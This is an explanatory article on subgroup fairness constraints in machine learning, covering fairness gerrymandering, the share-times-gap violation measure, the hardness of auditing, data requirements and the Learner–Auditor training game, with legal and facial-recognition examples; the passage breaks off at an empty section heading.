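# Subgroup fairness constraints in machine learning: the approach of Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu

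## How discrimination can hide in combinations of attributes

Subgroup fairness is a requirement on machine-learning models that make decisions about people. A model meets it when every group in a large, precisely specified collection receives positive decisions, or suffers mistakes, at close to the overall rate. The collection includes both the broad groups that law and policy usually name, such as women or black people, and combinations such as black women over 60. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) proposed the requirement for yes-or-no decisions in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, along with a method for training models that satisfy it. At about the same time, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) independently proposed multicalibration, a similar requirement for predicted probabilities, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*.

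The models at issue are binary classifiers, which take a description of a person and return a positive or negative label. A positive label might mean granting a loan or flagging a defendant as likely to reoffend, so it can bring a person money or a prison term. Developers train these classifiers on past cases whose true labels are known. Some features in the description, such as race, sex or age, are protected attributes, meaning that discrimination based on them is a concern.

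Statistical parity, the simplest test of equal treatment, requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups. If a bank approves 40% of male applicants, it should approve about 40% of female applicants too. When mistakes matter more than the decisions themselves, analysts often compare false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative true label whom the classifier labels positive. For a court classifier that predicts reoffending, it is the share of defendants who would not have reoffended whom the classifier flags anyway.

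Either test needs a list of groups, and the usual list takes protected attributes one at a time, such as men and women, then black people and white people. Parity across such a list is called marginal fairness. It is popular partly because it is easy to check, with only one rate to estimate per group. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) observe in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* that most fairness measures check only marginal fairness. Recent bias audits also mostly ignore combinations of attributes.

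### A classifier that passes every single-attribute test

Kearns and colleagues show the weakness of marginal fairness using a population with two binary attributes, race (black or white) and sex (male or female). The attributes are independent and uniformly distributed, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the population. The classifier labels only black men and white women positive.

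| Group | Share of people | Positive rate | Gap from overall rate (50%) | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1/2 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 1/2 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Black people | 1/2 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| White people | 1/2 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Black men | 1/4 | 100% | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| White women | 1/4 | 100% | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| Black women | 1/4 | 0% | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| White men | 1/4 | 0% | 1/2 | 0.125 |

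Suppose a classifier gives positive labels to all black men and white women, and negative labels to all white men and black women. If the four groups are the same size, the positive rate is 50% for men, women, black people and white people. An analyst who checks race and sex separately finds no disparity, although the two attributes together determine every decision.

The same pattern can appear in false positive rates. Suppose each person's true label is a fair coin flip, unrelated to race or sex. Then the false positive rate is 50% for black people, white people, men and women, each taken as a whole, but 100% for black men and white women and zero for black women and white men.

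Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts that look orderly but favour one side. It can happen without anyone intending it. A training procedure that must equalize rates for men and women, but has no constraints for other groups, may do so by favouring some women at the expense of others.

This problem arose in employment law long before machine learning. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Crenshaw (1989) examined DeGraffenreid v. General Motors, a suit that five black women brought over the company's seniority system. General Motors had hired no black women before 1964, and every black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in seniority-based layoffs during a recession. In 1976 the court found no sex discrimination, because the company had been hiring white women for years. It dismissed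 the race claim, recommending that the plaintiffs join another race case, and refused to let them combine the two grounds. The court worried about creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Crenshaw called this kind of reasoning a single-axis framework. Marginal fairness is much the same in statistical form, since it considers each protected attribute separately.

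Real software rarely produces gaps as clean as those in the table, but it can produce large ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives test results for a program that British police used to compare a suspect's photograph with custody photographs. The laboratory, which is Britain's national measurement institute, ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose own pictures it had left out of a reference set of about 180,000. Any match above the score threshold was therefore a false positive. At a threshold of 0.8 the false positive rate was 2.7% overall, 3.8% for women and 5.5% for black subjects. Among black subjects it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. Someone who saw only the race figures would suppose that black men had about twice the average rate, when in fact they had about a seventh of it. (The person in the searched photograph does not bear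 the cost of such an error. It falls on whoever in the database wrongly comes up, usually someone of the same ethnicity and sex.)

### Share times gap

Subgroup fairness replaces the short list of groups with a class of subgroups. A subgroup is any set of people that a rule over the protected attributes picks out. Kearns and colleagues measure how badly a classifier treats a subgroup by multiplying the subgroup's size by its gap from the overall rate. For statistical parity the condition is:

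share of the data in the subgroup × |positive rate in the subgroup − overall positive rate| ≤ gamma

The product on the left is the subgroup violation. Gamma is a number that the developer chooses, the largest violation that the constraint allows, and the classifier passes only if the condition holds for every subgroup in the class. The false positive version is:

share of the data in the subgroup with a negative true label × |false positive rate in the subgroup − overall false positive rate| ≤ gamma

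In this version, a group's share counts only the members whose true label is negative, since only they can be false positives. If a group makes up 20% of the data and one in ten of its members has a negative label, its weight is 0.02, and a gap of 40 points gives a violation of 0.008. In the race and sex example with coin-flip labels, the weight of each combination drops from 1/4 to 1/8 and its violation from 0.125 to 0.0625, while the gap stays at 1/2.

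Němeček and colleagues point out that the statistical parity product, multiplied out, is the difference between the probability that a person is in the subgroup and gets a positive label, and what that probability would be if membership and label were independent. If the violation is zero, knowing whether someone belongs to the subgroup does not help predict the decision. It follows that a subgroup and everybody outside it always have the same violation, and that no violation can exceed 0.25. The definition lets gamma run from 0 to 1, but a gamma of 0.25 or more imposes no constraint.

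Gamma is hard to interpret on its own because the gap it permits depends on the size of the group. At gamma = 0.01, the rate for a group that makes up half of the data can differ from the overall rate by up to 2 percentage points. The limit rises to 10 points for a group that is 10% of the data and 50 points for a group that is 2%. The constraint has no effect on groups smaller than 1%, since even a gap of 100 points would pass.

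The police figures give an example. Black women were 60 of the laboratory's 401 volunteers, about 15%, and white subjects were 42%. If each group made up the same share of the searches, the 7.2-point gap for Black women gives a violation of about 0.011. White subjects had a false positive rate of 0.04%, a gap of 2.7 points in their favour, and their violation is also about 0.011. A gamma of 0.01 narrowly catches both, and a gamma of 0.02 lets both through. The measure therefore gives about the same result for a large group with a mild advantage as for a small group whose false positive rate is several times the average.

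Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting by arguing that a rate calculated from a handful of people is mostly noise, so constraining it would make the classifier fit random variation in the sample. Courts have faced the same problem with small numbers. In Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, another case that Crenshaw discusses, the judges confined the plaintiff to statistics on black women alone. The numbers were so small that two more promotions would have brought black women up to their expected share of supervisors, and the court would not infer discrimination from them.

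The alternative is to cap the gap itself, regardless of subgroup size. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) criticizes both options. A cap on the gap alone treats a subgroup of ten people like one of ten thousand, and the gamma rule gives less weight to unfairness to small groups. Whatever its statistical merits, the gamma rule gives the smallest minorities the weakest protection.

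### Which subgroups should count

The definition works with any class of subgroups, and how strict it is depends on the class. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, call a classifier marginally fair when it meets the condition for a small class containing only one subgroup for each value of each protected attribute. Marginal fairness, the familiar test, is thus a special case of subgroup fairness, and the race and sex classifier passes it with gamma set to zero.

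No useful classifier could satisfy parity for every conceivable set of people, because every classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Suppose half the data has a negative true label and the overall false positive rate is 10%. The people who receive a false positive are then 5% of the data, and their false positive rate is 100% by construction. The gap is 90 percentage points, and multiplying it by the group's 5% share gives a violation of 0.045, well above any reasonable gamma.

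This set can be identified only after the classifier has made its errors, and a rule written to describe it would fail on the next batch of data. Kearns and colleagues compare the demand to protect such sets to overfitting, in which a model memorizes the quirks of its sample. Restricting the rules to protected attributes does not by itself remove the danger, because with enough attributes, or with finely graded ones such as exact date of birth, rules can single out nearly anyone.

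Individual fairness offers guarantees to each person instead of to groups on average. One version requires that similar people receive similar treatment. Another requires that a classifier never favour a less qualified person over a more qualified one. For binary classification, Kearns and colleagues interpret this as equal false positive rates across groups of one person each. These guarantees mean far more to the person concerned than an average over millions of strangers, but they need strong assumptions. Someone must supply a measure of similarity that people accept, or assume something about how true labels depend on the features. Group parity needs neither, which is a large part of its appeal.

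Subgroup fairness lies in between. The developer fixes a class of subgroups in advance, large enough to include the combinations that matter and structured enough that a sample can represent the whole population. The relevant measure of structure is the VC dimension, which describes how rich a class of rules is. For the linear subgroups described below, it is one more than the number of protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues show that the data needed to estimate every violation at once, to a given precision, grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimensions of the subgroup class and the class of classifiers. The number of subgroups hardly matters. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d combinations, over a million when d is 20, yet the data needed to estimate all their rates grows only in proportion to d. The approach requires no assumptions about the true labels.

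In practice, one of the two most common types of subgroup is the conjunction, which is defined by several attribute values at once, such as people who are black, female and over 60. Rules of this form are already used outside machine learning. Kearns and colleagues cite Facebook's hate-speech policy, which, as ProPublica described it in 2017, protected black women as a separate class because race and sex were both protected attributes.

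A linear subgroup contains everyone whose weighted sum of protected attributes passes a threshold. The sum can use income or age directly as a number, whereas a conjunction needs such attributes to be divided into bands first.

Every conjunction is also a linear subgroup. For example, if being black, being female and being over 60 each score one point, a threshold of three points selects exactly the people with all three characteristics. A threshold of two selects everyone with at least two of them, a subgroup that no single conjunction describes. Parity across linear subgroups is therefore stricter than parity across conjunctions. Němeček and colleagues prefer conjunctions partly because they expect the looser constraint to allow more accurate classifiers for the same gamma. They also prefer them because a linear rule may return a mix of partial groups, while a conjunction describes one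 group that a remedy can address.

Neither class contains every subgroup. In the race and sex example, the worst-treated set is black men and white women together. It has a share of 1/2 and a gap of 1/2, which gives a violation of 0.25, the maximum possible. No conjunction describes that set, and no weighted sum of race and sex separates it from the rest. Both classes contain each of the four combinations of race and sex, however, and each has a violation of 0.125, which is enough to detect the unfairness at any sensible gamma.

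### Training under the constraint, or auditing afterwards

A developer can build the requirement into training by searching for the classifier that makes the fewest errors among those whose violations stay within gamma for every subgroup in the class. Some classifier always satisfies this constraint if the developer allows models that give everyone the same label, since such models treat all groups alike. The practical question is how much accuracy a useful model must lose to satisfy it.

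In a post-hoc audit, as Kearns and colleagues formulate it, the auditor sees each person's protected attributes and true label, along with the finished classifier's decision. The auditor doesn't need the other features and may not even know they exist, as when a credit-scoring company uses consumer data it has bought. The audit either passes the classifier as fair or returns a certificate of unfairness, which is a specific subgroup whose fairness violation is too large. An outside body can therefore run the audit without the developer's code.

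However, an audit does not fix the bias it finds. The National Physical Laboratory's post-hoc audit of a short, fixed list of groups pointed to an obvious remedy, which was to raise the match threshold. At a threshold of 0.9 the software returned no false positives for anyone, but it found the right person in 91.9% of the searches that should have succeeded, down from 99.0% at 0.8. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that police chiefs learned of the bias from an earlier review in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The Home Office said that it had since procured a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias. A fairness constraint applied during training requires the developer to settle the trade-off between errors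 and parity before anyone depends on the system.

Training under the constraint still requires auditing, because the procedure has to find the subgroup the current model treats worst. Writing out a separate condition for every subgroup would be impractical when there are millions. Němeček and colleagues instead use a solver that computes a classifier, searches for its most unfair subgroup, adds a condition for that subgroup alone and solves again. Often fewer than ten added conditions were enough.

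## What theory says about finding the worst-treated subgroup

Adding one condition at a time works only if the developer can find the subgroup that the current classifier treats worst. A computer can check every group when there are only a handful, but Kearns and colleagues prove that searching through millions is as hard as a well-studied problem in learning theory. Separately, a sample may contain too few members of a group to show how the classifier treats them.

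### Auditing as a guessing problem

An auditor can search for an unfairly treated subgroup by trying to predict the classifier's decisions from people's protected attributes alone. If the decisions are unrelated to those attributes, no prediction rule does better than chance. If the classifier disfavours some subgroup, the auditor can beat chance by predicting "negative" for its members and "positive" for everyone else. Conversely, a rule over the protected attributes that beats chance reveals an unfairly treated subgroup.

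The arithmetic is simplest when the classifier labels half of all people positive. Suppose a subgroup makes up 20% of the population and has a positive rate of 30%. Its violation is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Guessing "negative" is right for 70% of its members, or 14% of the population. Everyone else must have a positive rate of 55% to bring the overall rate to 50%, so guessing "positive" for them is right for 44% of the population. The auditor gets 58% of the decisions right, 8 points better than chance.

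Kearns and colleagues prove the general case with a pair of lemmas. One starts from an unfair subgroup. Say its positive rate is above one half (if it is below, the auditor swaps the guesses). The auditor guesses "positive" for members and "negative" for everyone else. Among members the guess is right with probability 1/2 + gap. Among everyone else the positive rate must be below one half, so the guess is right more than half the time. The accuracy is therefore greater than

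share × (1/2 + gap) + (1 − share) × 1/2 = 1/2 + share × gap

and a subgroup with violation v yields a rule that beats chance by at least v.

The converse lemma shows that a rule that beats chance by a margin m yields a subgroup with a violation of at least m/2. The margin is the sum of two parts. The people for whom the rule predicts "positive" contribute their share times the amount by which their positive rate exceeds one half, and everyone else contributes their share times the amount by which their negative rate exceeds one half. At least one part must be m/2 or more, and the people who contribute it form the subgroup. They may be the people for whom the rule predicts "negative", so Kearns and colleagues assume that the class contains the complement of every subgroup in it, as most natural classes do.

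Learning theorists call the guessing problem weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the class has to fit the data perfectly, and "weak" means that the learner only has to beat chance by a modest margin when some rule in the class beats it by a larger one. The formal definition of an audit similarly uses two thresholds. If some subgroup's violation reaches the higher threshold, the auditor must, with high probability, return a subgroup whose violation reaches the lower one. If no violation exceeds the lower threshold, the auditor must pass the classifier.

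Theorem 3.2 in Kearns and colleagues turns an algorithm for either task into an algorithm for the other, and the guarantee halves each way:

- From auditing to learning: suppose an auditor returns a subgroup with a violation of at least m/2 − ε whenever one of m/2 exists, where ε is a small error. Used as a learner, it returns a rule that beats chance by at least m/2 − ε when the best rule beats it by m.
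- From learning to auditing: suppose a learner returns a rule with a margin of at least v − ε whenever one of v exists. Used as an auditor on a classifier with a violation of v, it returns a subgroup with a violation of at least (v − ε)/2.

Under these guarantees, an audit of a classifier with a violation of 0.04 might find a subgroup with a violation of only about 0.02. A developer who had set gamma at 0.03 would then wrongly conclude that the classifier passed.

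*Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) removes the halving by deriving an exact relation between accuracy and violation. When half of the decisions are positive, a rule's accuracy differs from one half by exactly twice the violation of the subgroup it picks out. In the example, an accuracy of 58% corresponds to a violation of 0.04. The halving arose because the lemma that starts from an unfair subgroup includes the gain in accuracy among members but omits an equal gain among everyone else. It follows from the exact relation that the best guessing rule picks out the worst-treated subgroup, and that a rule within ε of the best accuracy picks out a subgroup whose violation is within ε/2 of the largest.

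Theorem 3.2 covers only classifiers whose overall positive rate is one half. At other rates, accuracy alone can be misleading. Suppose a classifier labels 10% of people positive, and a subgroup with 20% of the population has a positive rate of 30%. The violation is again 0.04. Guessing "positive" for members and "negative" for everyone else is right 82% of the time, but guessing "negative" for everybody is right 90% of the time. A learner that simply minimizes mistakes would therefore select no one and find no unfairness. The general form of Hsu and colleagues' relation instead compares the rule's accuracy with what it would be if membership and decision were independent. Here that is 74%, and the rule's accuracy is 8 points higher, which is again twice the violation.

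Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, avoid this problem by giving positive and negative decisions equal total weight. They compare two sets of people, such as those who received positive decisions and those who received negative ones, and look for the subgroup whose share differs most between the sets. In the example, the subgroup makes up 60% of the positives and about 16% of the negatives, a difference of 44 points. Němeček and colleagues proved in 2026 that this difference equals the violation divided by the product of the overall positive and negative rates; in the example, the calculation is 0.04 / (0.1 × 0.9). The product is the same for every subgroup, so the subgroup with the largest difference also has the largest violation. An audit is therefore an ordinary classification problem with weighted examples, whatever the overall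 rate.

Auditing false positive rates requires only a small change. The auditor runs the same search among the people whose true label is negative, then multiplies the violation by their share of the data.

### When the search is intractable

Learning theorists had already shown, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, that agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case even for simple classes of rules. This means that no algorithm can always solve it in polynomial time, a time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A fast auditor would give a fast learner, so auditing is also intractable in the worst case. Theorem 3.6 in Kearns and colleagues covers conjunctions of yes-or-no attributes, linear subgroups, and subgroups defined by polynomial thresholds of bounded degree. For each of these classes, there are populations on which no polynomial-time algorithm solves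 the auditing problem, for either statistical parity or false positive rates. Earlier work had shown that training a linear classifier with equal false positive rates can be intractable, and this result shows that even checking a finished classifier can be intractable when the class of subgroups is rich.

The theorem shows that hard populations exist, but it does not show that any actual population is one of them. It also concerns how the running time grows with the number of attributes, so it does not apply when there are few enough groups to check one by one.

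How quickly the list becomes too long depends on the attributes. A conjunction over yes-or-no attributes can require an attribute, require its absence or ignore it, so p attributes give at most 3^p conjunctions. Race and sex, with two values each, give nine, counting the whole population as one. In general, an attribute with k values multiplies the count by k + 1. Němeček and colleagues counted the conjunctions in five data sets from a 2018 US census survey of California:

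| Data set | People | Protected attributes | Conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 195,665 | 4 | 1,229 |
| Travel time | 172,508 | 6 | 47,339 |
| Mobility | 80,329 | 11 | 11,567,699 |
| Employment | 378,817 | 11 | 18,381,599 |
| Public coverage | 138,554 | 12 | 56,008,799 |

Any computer can check 1,229 groups. Naively checking 56 million groups against 138,554 people takes nearly 8 trillion membership tests, and training under the constraint requires a new audit every time the classifier changes. The census data in the 2025 paper by Němeček and colleagues have 14 protected attributes, which form more than 5 billion conjunctions.

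There are infinitely many linear subgroups, because the weights can take any value, but many of them pick out the same people in a given sample. With d attributes and n people, the number of distinct groups they can pick out grows at most in proportion to n^(d+1). An auditor can check that many for one or two attributes, but 18 attributes would give far too many to check.

The equivalence between auditing and learning holds for each data set separately, so if logistic regression, boosting or another standard method learns well from a particular set of decisions, it can also audit them well. The theory assumes an oracle, a subroutine that solves the learning problem perfectly. In practice, Kearns and colleagues use a heuristic instead.

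If a heuristic returns a subgroup, anyone can confirm the violation by counting, but if it returns nothing, the classifier may be fair or the heuristic may have missed the subgroup. Hsu and colleagues object that linear regression, the usual heuristic, has no theoretical guarantee. They also distrust general-purpose optimization solvers, because rounding errors and complicated shortcuts can lead a solver to report that no unfair subgroup exists when one does. Němeček and colleagues are more willing to use solvers. Since no method can be fast on every population, they accept one that can take exponential time but, whenever it finishes, proves that the subgroup it found is the worst-treated.

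### Auditing Gaussian data

A population constructed to make auditing hard may look nothing like a real one, so it matters whether auditing is easier when the attributes follow a well-behaved distribution. The standard test case is a Gaussian distribution with independent attributes, each following a bell curve centred on zero.

Theorem 3.2 does not help here. Fast learning algorithms exist for Gaussian data, but they are not guaranteed to find a rule that beats chance when the best rule beats it only slightly. Boosting, the usual way to strengthen a weak learner, reweights the examples, so the data may no longer be Gaussian. Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by using their exact relation, under which the violation among subgroups of a fixed size depends only on the rule's accuracy. The auditor can therefore run a learner on the original data for each size and keep the worst subgroup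 found.

For linear subgroups whose boundary is a plane through the origin, this gives an algorithm with a provable bound on its error. Such a plane splits the population exactly in half, so there is only one subgroup size to try. For any tolerance ε, the algorithm returns a half of the population whose gap from the overall rate is within 2ε of the largest possible. The running time and the amount of data are polynomial in the number of attributes, with an exponent that grows as ε shrinks. This makes the algorithm a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which Hsu and colleagues describe as the first for auditing a nontrivial combinatorial class of subgroups.

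The audit is unlikely to be used in practice. One step takes time on the order of d, the number of attributes, raised to a multiple of 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, the exponent is a multiple of 10,000. The guarantee also covers only subgroups that make up half the population, never a minority. It assumes Gaussian attributes, which race and sex are not. Known tests can check this assumption in about the same time as the audit takes, by comparing the averages of powers and products of the attributes with their Gaussian values. If the data pass and the audit finds no unfair subgroup, the classifier is fair to every subgroup the guarantee covers, up to the tolerance.

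Moving the plane away from the origin allows subgroups of any size, and Hsu and colleagues prove that auditing these subgroups is hard even on Gaussian data. Their proof relies on a cryptography problem called Learning With Errors. A solver receives many lists of numbers, each with a label, and must determine whether the labels are random or follow a hidden rule. Under the rule, each label is a weighted sum of its list, with secret weights and a little added noise, wrapped around like the hours on a clock. Experts widely believe that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem. Regev, who introduced it, tied its difficulty to that of a classic problem about finding short vectors in lattices, for which the fastest known algorithms take exponential time.

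To turn this problem into an audit, Hsu and colleagues treat each label as a classifier's decision, positive if it falls in one half of the clock and negative otherwise. Random labels become random decisions, which are fair to every subgroup. Labels generated from a secret become decisions that alternate in thin parallel stripes across the population, and some linear subgroup then has a positive rate slightly different from the overall rate. An auditor that could detect this difference would solve Learning With Errors.

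If that problem is as hard as experts believe, no polynomial-time auditor can guarantee finding a subgroup whose violation is at least 1/d^c of the worst one, for any constant c > 0. Nor can it guarantee finding one whose violation is within an additive error of the worst, if that error must shrink slightly faster than 1/√(log d). Deciding whether an unfair subgroup exists, without identifying it, is just as hard.

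The 2024 proof needed at least one plane away from the origin. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, prove the same limits for planes through the origin, under the same assumption. To picture their argument, suppose a plane cuts the striped population in half at its centre, parallel to the stripes. On one side, the stripes alternate outwards from the cut, starting with a positive one. A Gaussian population thins out with distance from the centre, so each positive stripe holds slightly more people than the negative stripe beyond it, and the positive rate on that side is a little above one half. On the other side, it is a little below.

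The hardness results are consistent with the approximation scheme, whose tolerance stays fixed as the number of attributes grows. They concern tolerances that shrink as attributes are added, and violations too small for a fixed tolerance to catch. Even for the widest stripes Huang and Juba consider, their proof guarantees a violation of only about 0.008. The results therefore matter most to an auditor who wants to rule out very small violations. They leave the constants unspecified, so they give no figure for 12 or 18 attributes. Both papers deal with linear subgroups. Hsu and colleagues suggest studying conjunctions on well-behaved data next, because conjunctions are more natural in an audit and, since they are less expressive, may allow a better guarantee.

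### How much data the estimates need

Even a perfect search can only find the worst subgroup in the sample, which may not be the worst in the population. In the bound that Kearns and colleagues prove, the VC dimension sets the size of the error. If the sample contains m people then, with high probability, every violation measured in it lies within roughly

√((VC dimension of the subgroups + VC dimension of the classifiers) / m)

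of its value in the population, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes about four times as much data. The VC dimension of the classifiers appears because training chooses a classifier using the same sample. An auditor who tests one finished classifier on fresh data can drop it. For linear subgroups over 18 attributes, the remaining VC dimension is 19, and an error of 0.01 then calls for something like 19 / 0.01² = 190,000 people.

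The bound depends only weakly on the number of subgroups because large chance errors are rare. The probability that the estimate for one subgroup is off by more than t falls exponentially with m × t². The sample size needed to guard against a misleading estimate in any of the 3^p conjunctions therefore grows only with the logarithm of 3^p, which is proportional to p.

The 2025 paper by Němeček and colleagues gives the constants for conjunctions. Suppose there are 18 yes-or-no attributes and half of the decisions are positive. Their theorem, translated from their measure into violations, then implies with 95% confidence that the largest violation in the population exceeds the largest in a sample of size m by at most √(40.4/m). For a sample of 1,994, this bound is 0.14, more than half of the maximum possible violation of 0.25. Lowering it to 0.01 would take about 400,000 people, more than any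 of the five census data sets contains.

Such guarantees have to hold for the least favourable population, and estimates are usually more accurate than guaranteed. Němeček and colleagues tested their estimates in ten comparisons using census data, with samples ranging from 1,000 people to the full data. The search considered only subgroups with at least ten members. The largest discrepancy between subgroup shares was close to its full-data value even in fairly small samples. Total variation and Wasserstein distance, two standard measures of the distance between whole distributions, were still changing as the samples grew.

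### Groups too small to register

The bounds of Kearns and colleagues apply to a group's share of the population multiplied by its gap, so they limit the gap itself much less tightly. As with gamma, the tolerance has to be divided by the group's share to get the uncertainty in the gap. An error of 0.01 leaves the gap uncertain by 20 percentage points for a group that makes up 5% of the population, and gives no information about the gap for a group that makes up 1%.

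The weighting also caps a small group's violation, so a gamma of 0.01 has no effect on groups below 1% of the data. Ten people in a data set of 1,994 make up 0.5% of the total. Even if a classifier labels those ten positive and everyone else negative, which is the most extreme case possible, the gap is 99.5 points and the violation is only 0.00499. With gamma at 0.01, a group in this data set needs at least 21 members before any treatment of it could break the constraint. The cap is usually even lower for false positive rates.

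The figure of 1,994 is the size of Communities and Crime, a data set that Kearns and colleagues used in their experiments. Each record describes a community, not a person. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, treated its 18 protected attributes as yes-or-no and counted the records in each cell, meaning each complete combination of the 18 values. They did the same for three other benchmarks with fewer attributes:

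| Data set | Records | Possible cells | Occupied cells | Cells with at most 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | 3,365 | 24 | 24 | 3 |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 262,144 | 1,180 | 1,175 |

In Communities and Crime, fewer than one in 200 possible cells contains any record, and the occupied cells hold fewer than two records on average. Only five cells hold more than 1% of the data. The other 1,175 occupied cells cannot violate the constraint at a gamma of 0.01, whatever the classifier does. The constraint still applies to broader subgroups that combine many cells, such as those defined by one or two attributes. But for most full combinations of attributes, this data set cannot show whether the classifier is fair.

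The ceiling on small groups shortens the search, because adding a condition to a conjunction never makes the group larger. Once a conjunction's share of the population falls below gamma, neither it nor any narrower version can violate the constraint, so the auditor can skip them all. The hardness result still holds, because a population can have a vast number of conjunctions above the cutoff.

Removing the weighting would not help small groups much. Kim and colleagues measure the gap directly, by comparing the distribution of a model's scores inside a subgroup with the distribution outside it. They prove that the error of the estimate depends on the number of subgroups only through a logarithm, but that it shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size (or its complement's, if that is smaller). One term of their bound is

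2B × √(2 × log(2 × n × number of subgroups) / size of the smallest group)

where n is the sample size and B caps the functions used to compare the scores. With B = 1 and functions between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 1. For 1,994 records, 1,180 subgroups and a smallest group of ten, this term alone is 3.5, so the bound guarantees nothing. With a smallest group of 500 it is still 0.5.

Kearns and colleagues justify the weighting by the noise in small groups, and coin tossing shows how large that noise can be. Suppose a classifier decides by coin flip for 1,000 groups of ten people each. In about two of the groups, all ten decisions will be the same. An audit that looked only at gaps would flag those groups as the most unfairly treated, even though the classifier treats everyone alike.

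Kim and colleagues conclude that limited data cannot support a guarantee for every subgroup. Their training method leaves out cells below a minimum size, set at 1% of the data for Communities and Crime. It adds back every group defined by one or two attributes, so that fairness on these familiar groups does not depend on the cutoff. With 18 yes-or-no attributes, this gives at most 653 groups instead of 262,144 cells.

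## How the learning algorithm works and what is proved about it

Kearns and colleagues frame the search for the most accurate classifier that satisfies the fairness constraint with tolerance gamma as a two-player game. The Learner proposes classifiers, and the Auditor looks for the subgroup they treat worst and penalizes the Learner for it. When neither player can gain much by changing strategy, the Learner's classifier nearly satisfies the constraint and is nearly as accurate as the constraint allows. The derivation uses false positive rates, but it also works for false negative rates and statistical parity. It treats the training sample as the whole population, so the theorems' error bounds do not include sampling error.

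### One pair of constraints per subgroup

The Learner chooses a randomized classifier, which is a list of ordinary classifiers with a probability attached to each. The system draws one classifier from the list for every decision. The randomized classifier's error rate is the average of the error rates on the list, weighted by probability, and the same holds for its false positive rate on any group. Suppose one classifier has a false positive rate of 30% for women and 10% for men, and another has the reverse. Drawing each with equal probability gives a rate of 20% for both sexes, although neither classifier has equal rates on its own.

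Mixtures can be more accurate than any single classifier that meets the same constraint. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which only two deterministic classifiers satisfy exact statistical parity. One labels everybody positive and the other labels everybody negative, so each is wrong half the time. A randomized classifier that also satisfies parity is wrong 3/8 of the time.

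The subgroup constraint contains an absolute value, since a group's rate can be too low or too high. Kearns and colleagues split it into two conditions for each subgroup:

- Too few false positives: weight × (overall rate − subgroup rate) ≤ gamma
- Too many false positives: weight × (subgroup rate − overall rate) ≤ gamma

The weight is the share of the data that belongs to the subgroup and has a negative true label. The Learner must minimize the mixture's error subject to both conditions for every subgroup in the class.

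There are infinitely many linear rules, but they can label a given sample in only finitely many ways. Two classifiers that give everyone in the sample the same labels have the same error and the same violations, so the problem only has to include one of them. Sauer's lemma limits the number of labellings to about n^d, up to a constant factor, for n people and a class of VC dimension d. The problem therefore has one unknown probability for each possible labelling and one pair of conditions for each distinct subgroup in the sample.

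There are still far too many classifiers and subgroups to list. For linear subgroups over 18 attributes, the VC dimension is 19, and 1,994^19 is more than 10^62. Kearns and colleagues need finiteness only for the proof. Error and violations are both linear in the probabilities assigned to the classifiers, so the finite problem is a linear program, and a developer can replace its hard constraints with penalties without changing the best achievable value.

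### Penalties with a cap

The standard way to make this replacement is the Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for each condition to the quantity that the Learner wants to minimize:

payoff = error + sum over all conditions of [penalty weight × (violation in that direction − gamma)]

The Auditor chooses nonnegative penalty weights to maximize the payoff, while the Learner tries to minimize it. If the Learner's mixture breaks a condition, the Auditor can raise the penalty weight on that condition without limit. If it breaks none, every bracket is zero or negative, and the Auditor does best by setting all the weights to zero. The Learner's best choice is therefore the most accurate mixture that breaks no condition, and its error is called OPT. By the minimax theorem, the game has the same value whichever player moves first.

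Kearns and colleagues cap the sum of all penalty weights at a number C, because without a limit it would be impossible to prove that an algorithm converges in a reasonable time. Since the payoff is linear in the weights, the Auditor always has a best strategy that either applies no penalty or puts all of C on one subgroup in one direction.

The cap weakens the constraint, because the Learner can now decide that a violation is worth the fine. Theorem 4.5 in Kearns and colleagues shows by how much. Suppose the two players reach an approximate equilibrium, in which neither could improve the payoff by more than ν by switching strategy. Then:

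- the mixture's error is at most OPT + 2ν
- no subgroup's violation exceeds gamma + (1 + 2ν)/C

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the mixture exceeds gamma by an amount v for its worst-treated subgroup. The Auditor could put all of C on that subgroup and obtain a payoff of error + C × v, so the current payoff is at least that minus ν. The Learner could switch to the best fair mixture, whose payoff is at most OPT whatever the penalties, so the current payoff is at most OPT + ν. Together these give

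error + C × v ≤ OPT + 2ν

Since C × v is not negative, the error is at most OPT + 2ν. Since OPT is at most 1 and the error is at least 0, v is at most (1 + 2ν)/C.

### How each player computes a reply

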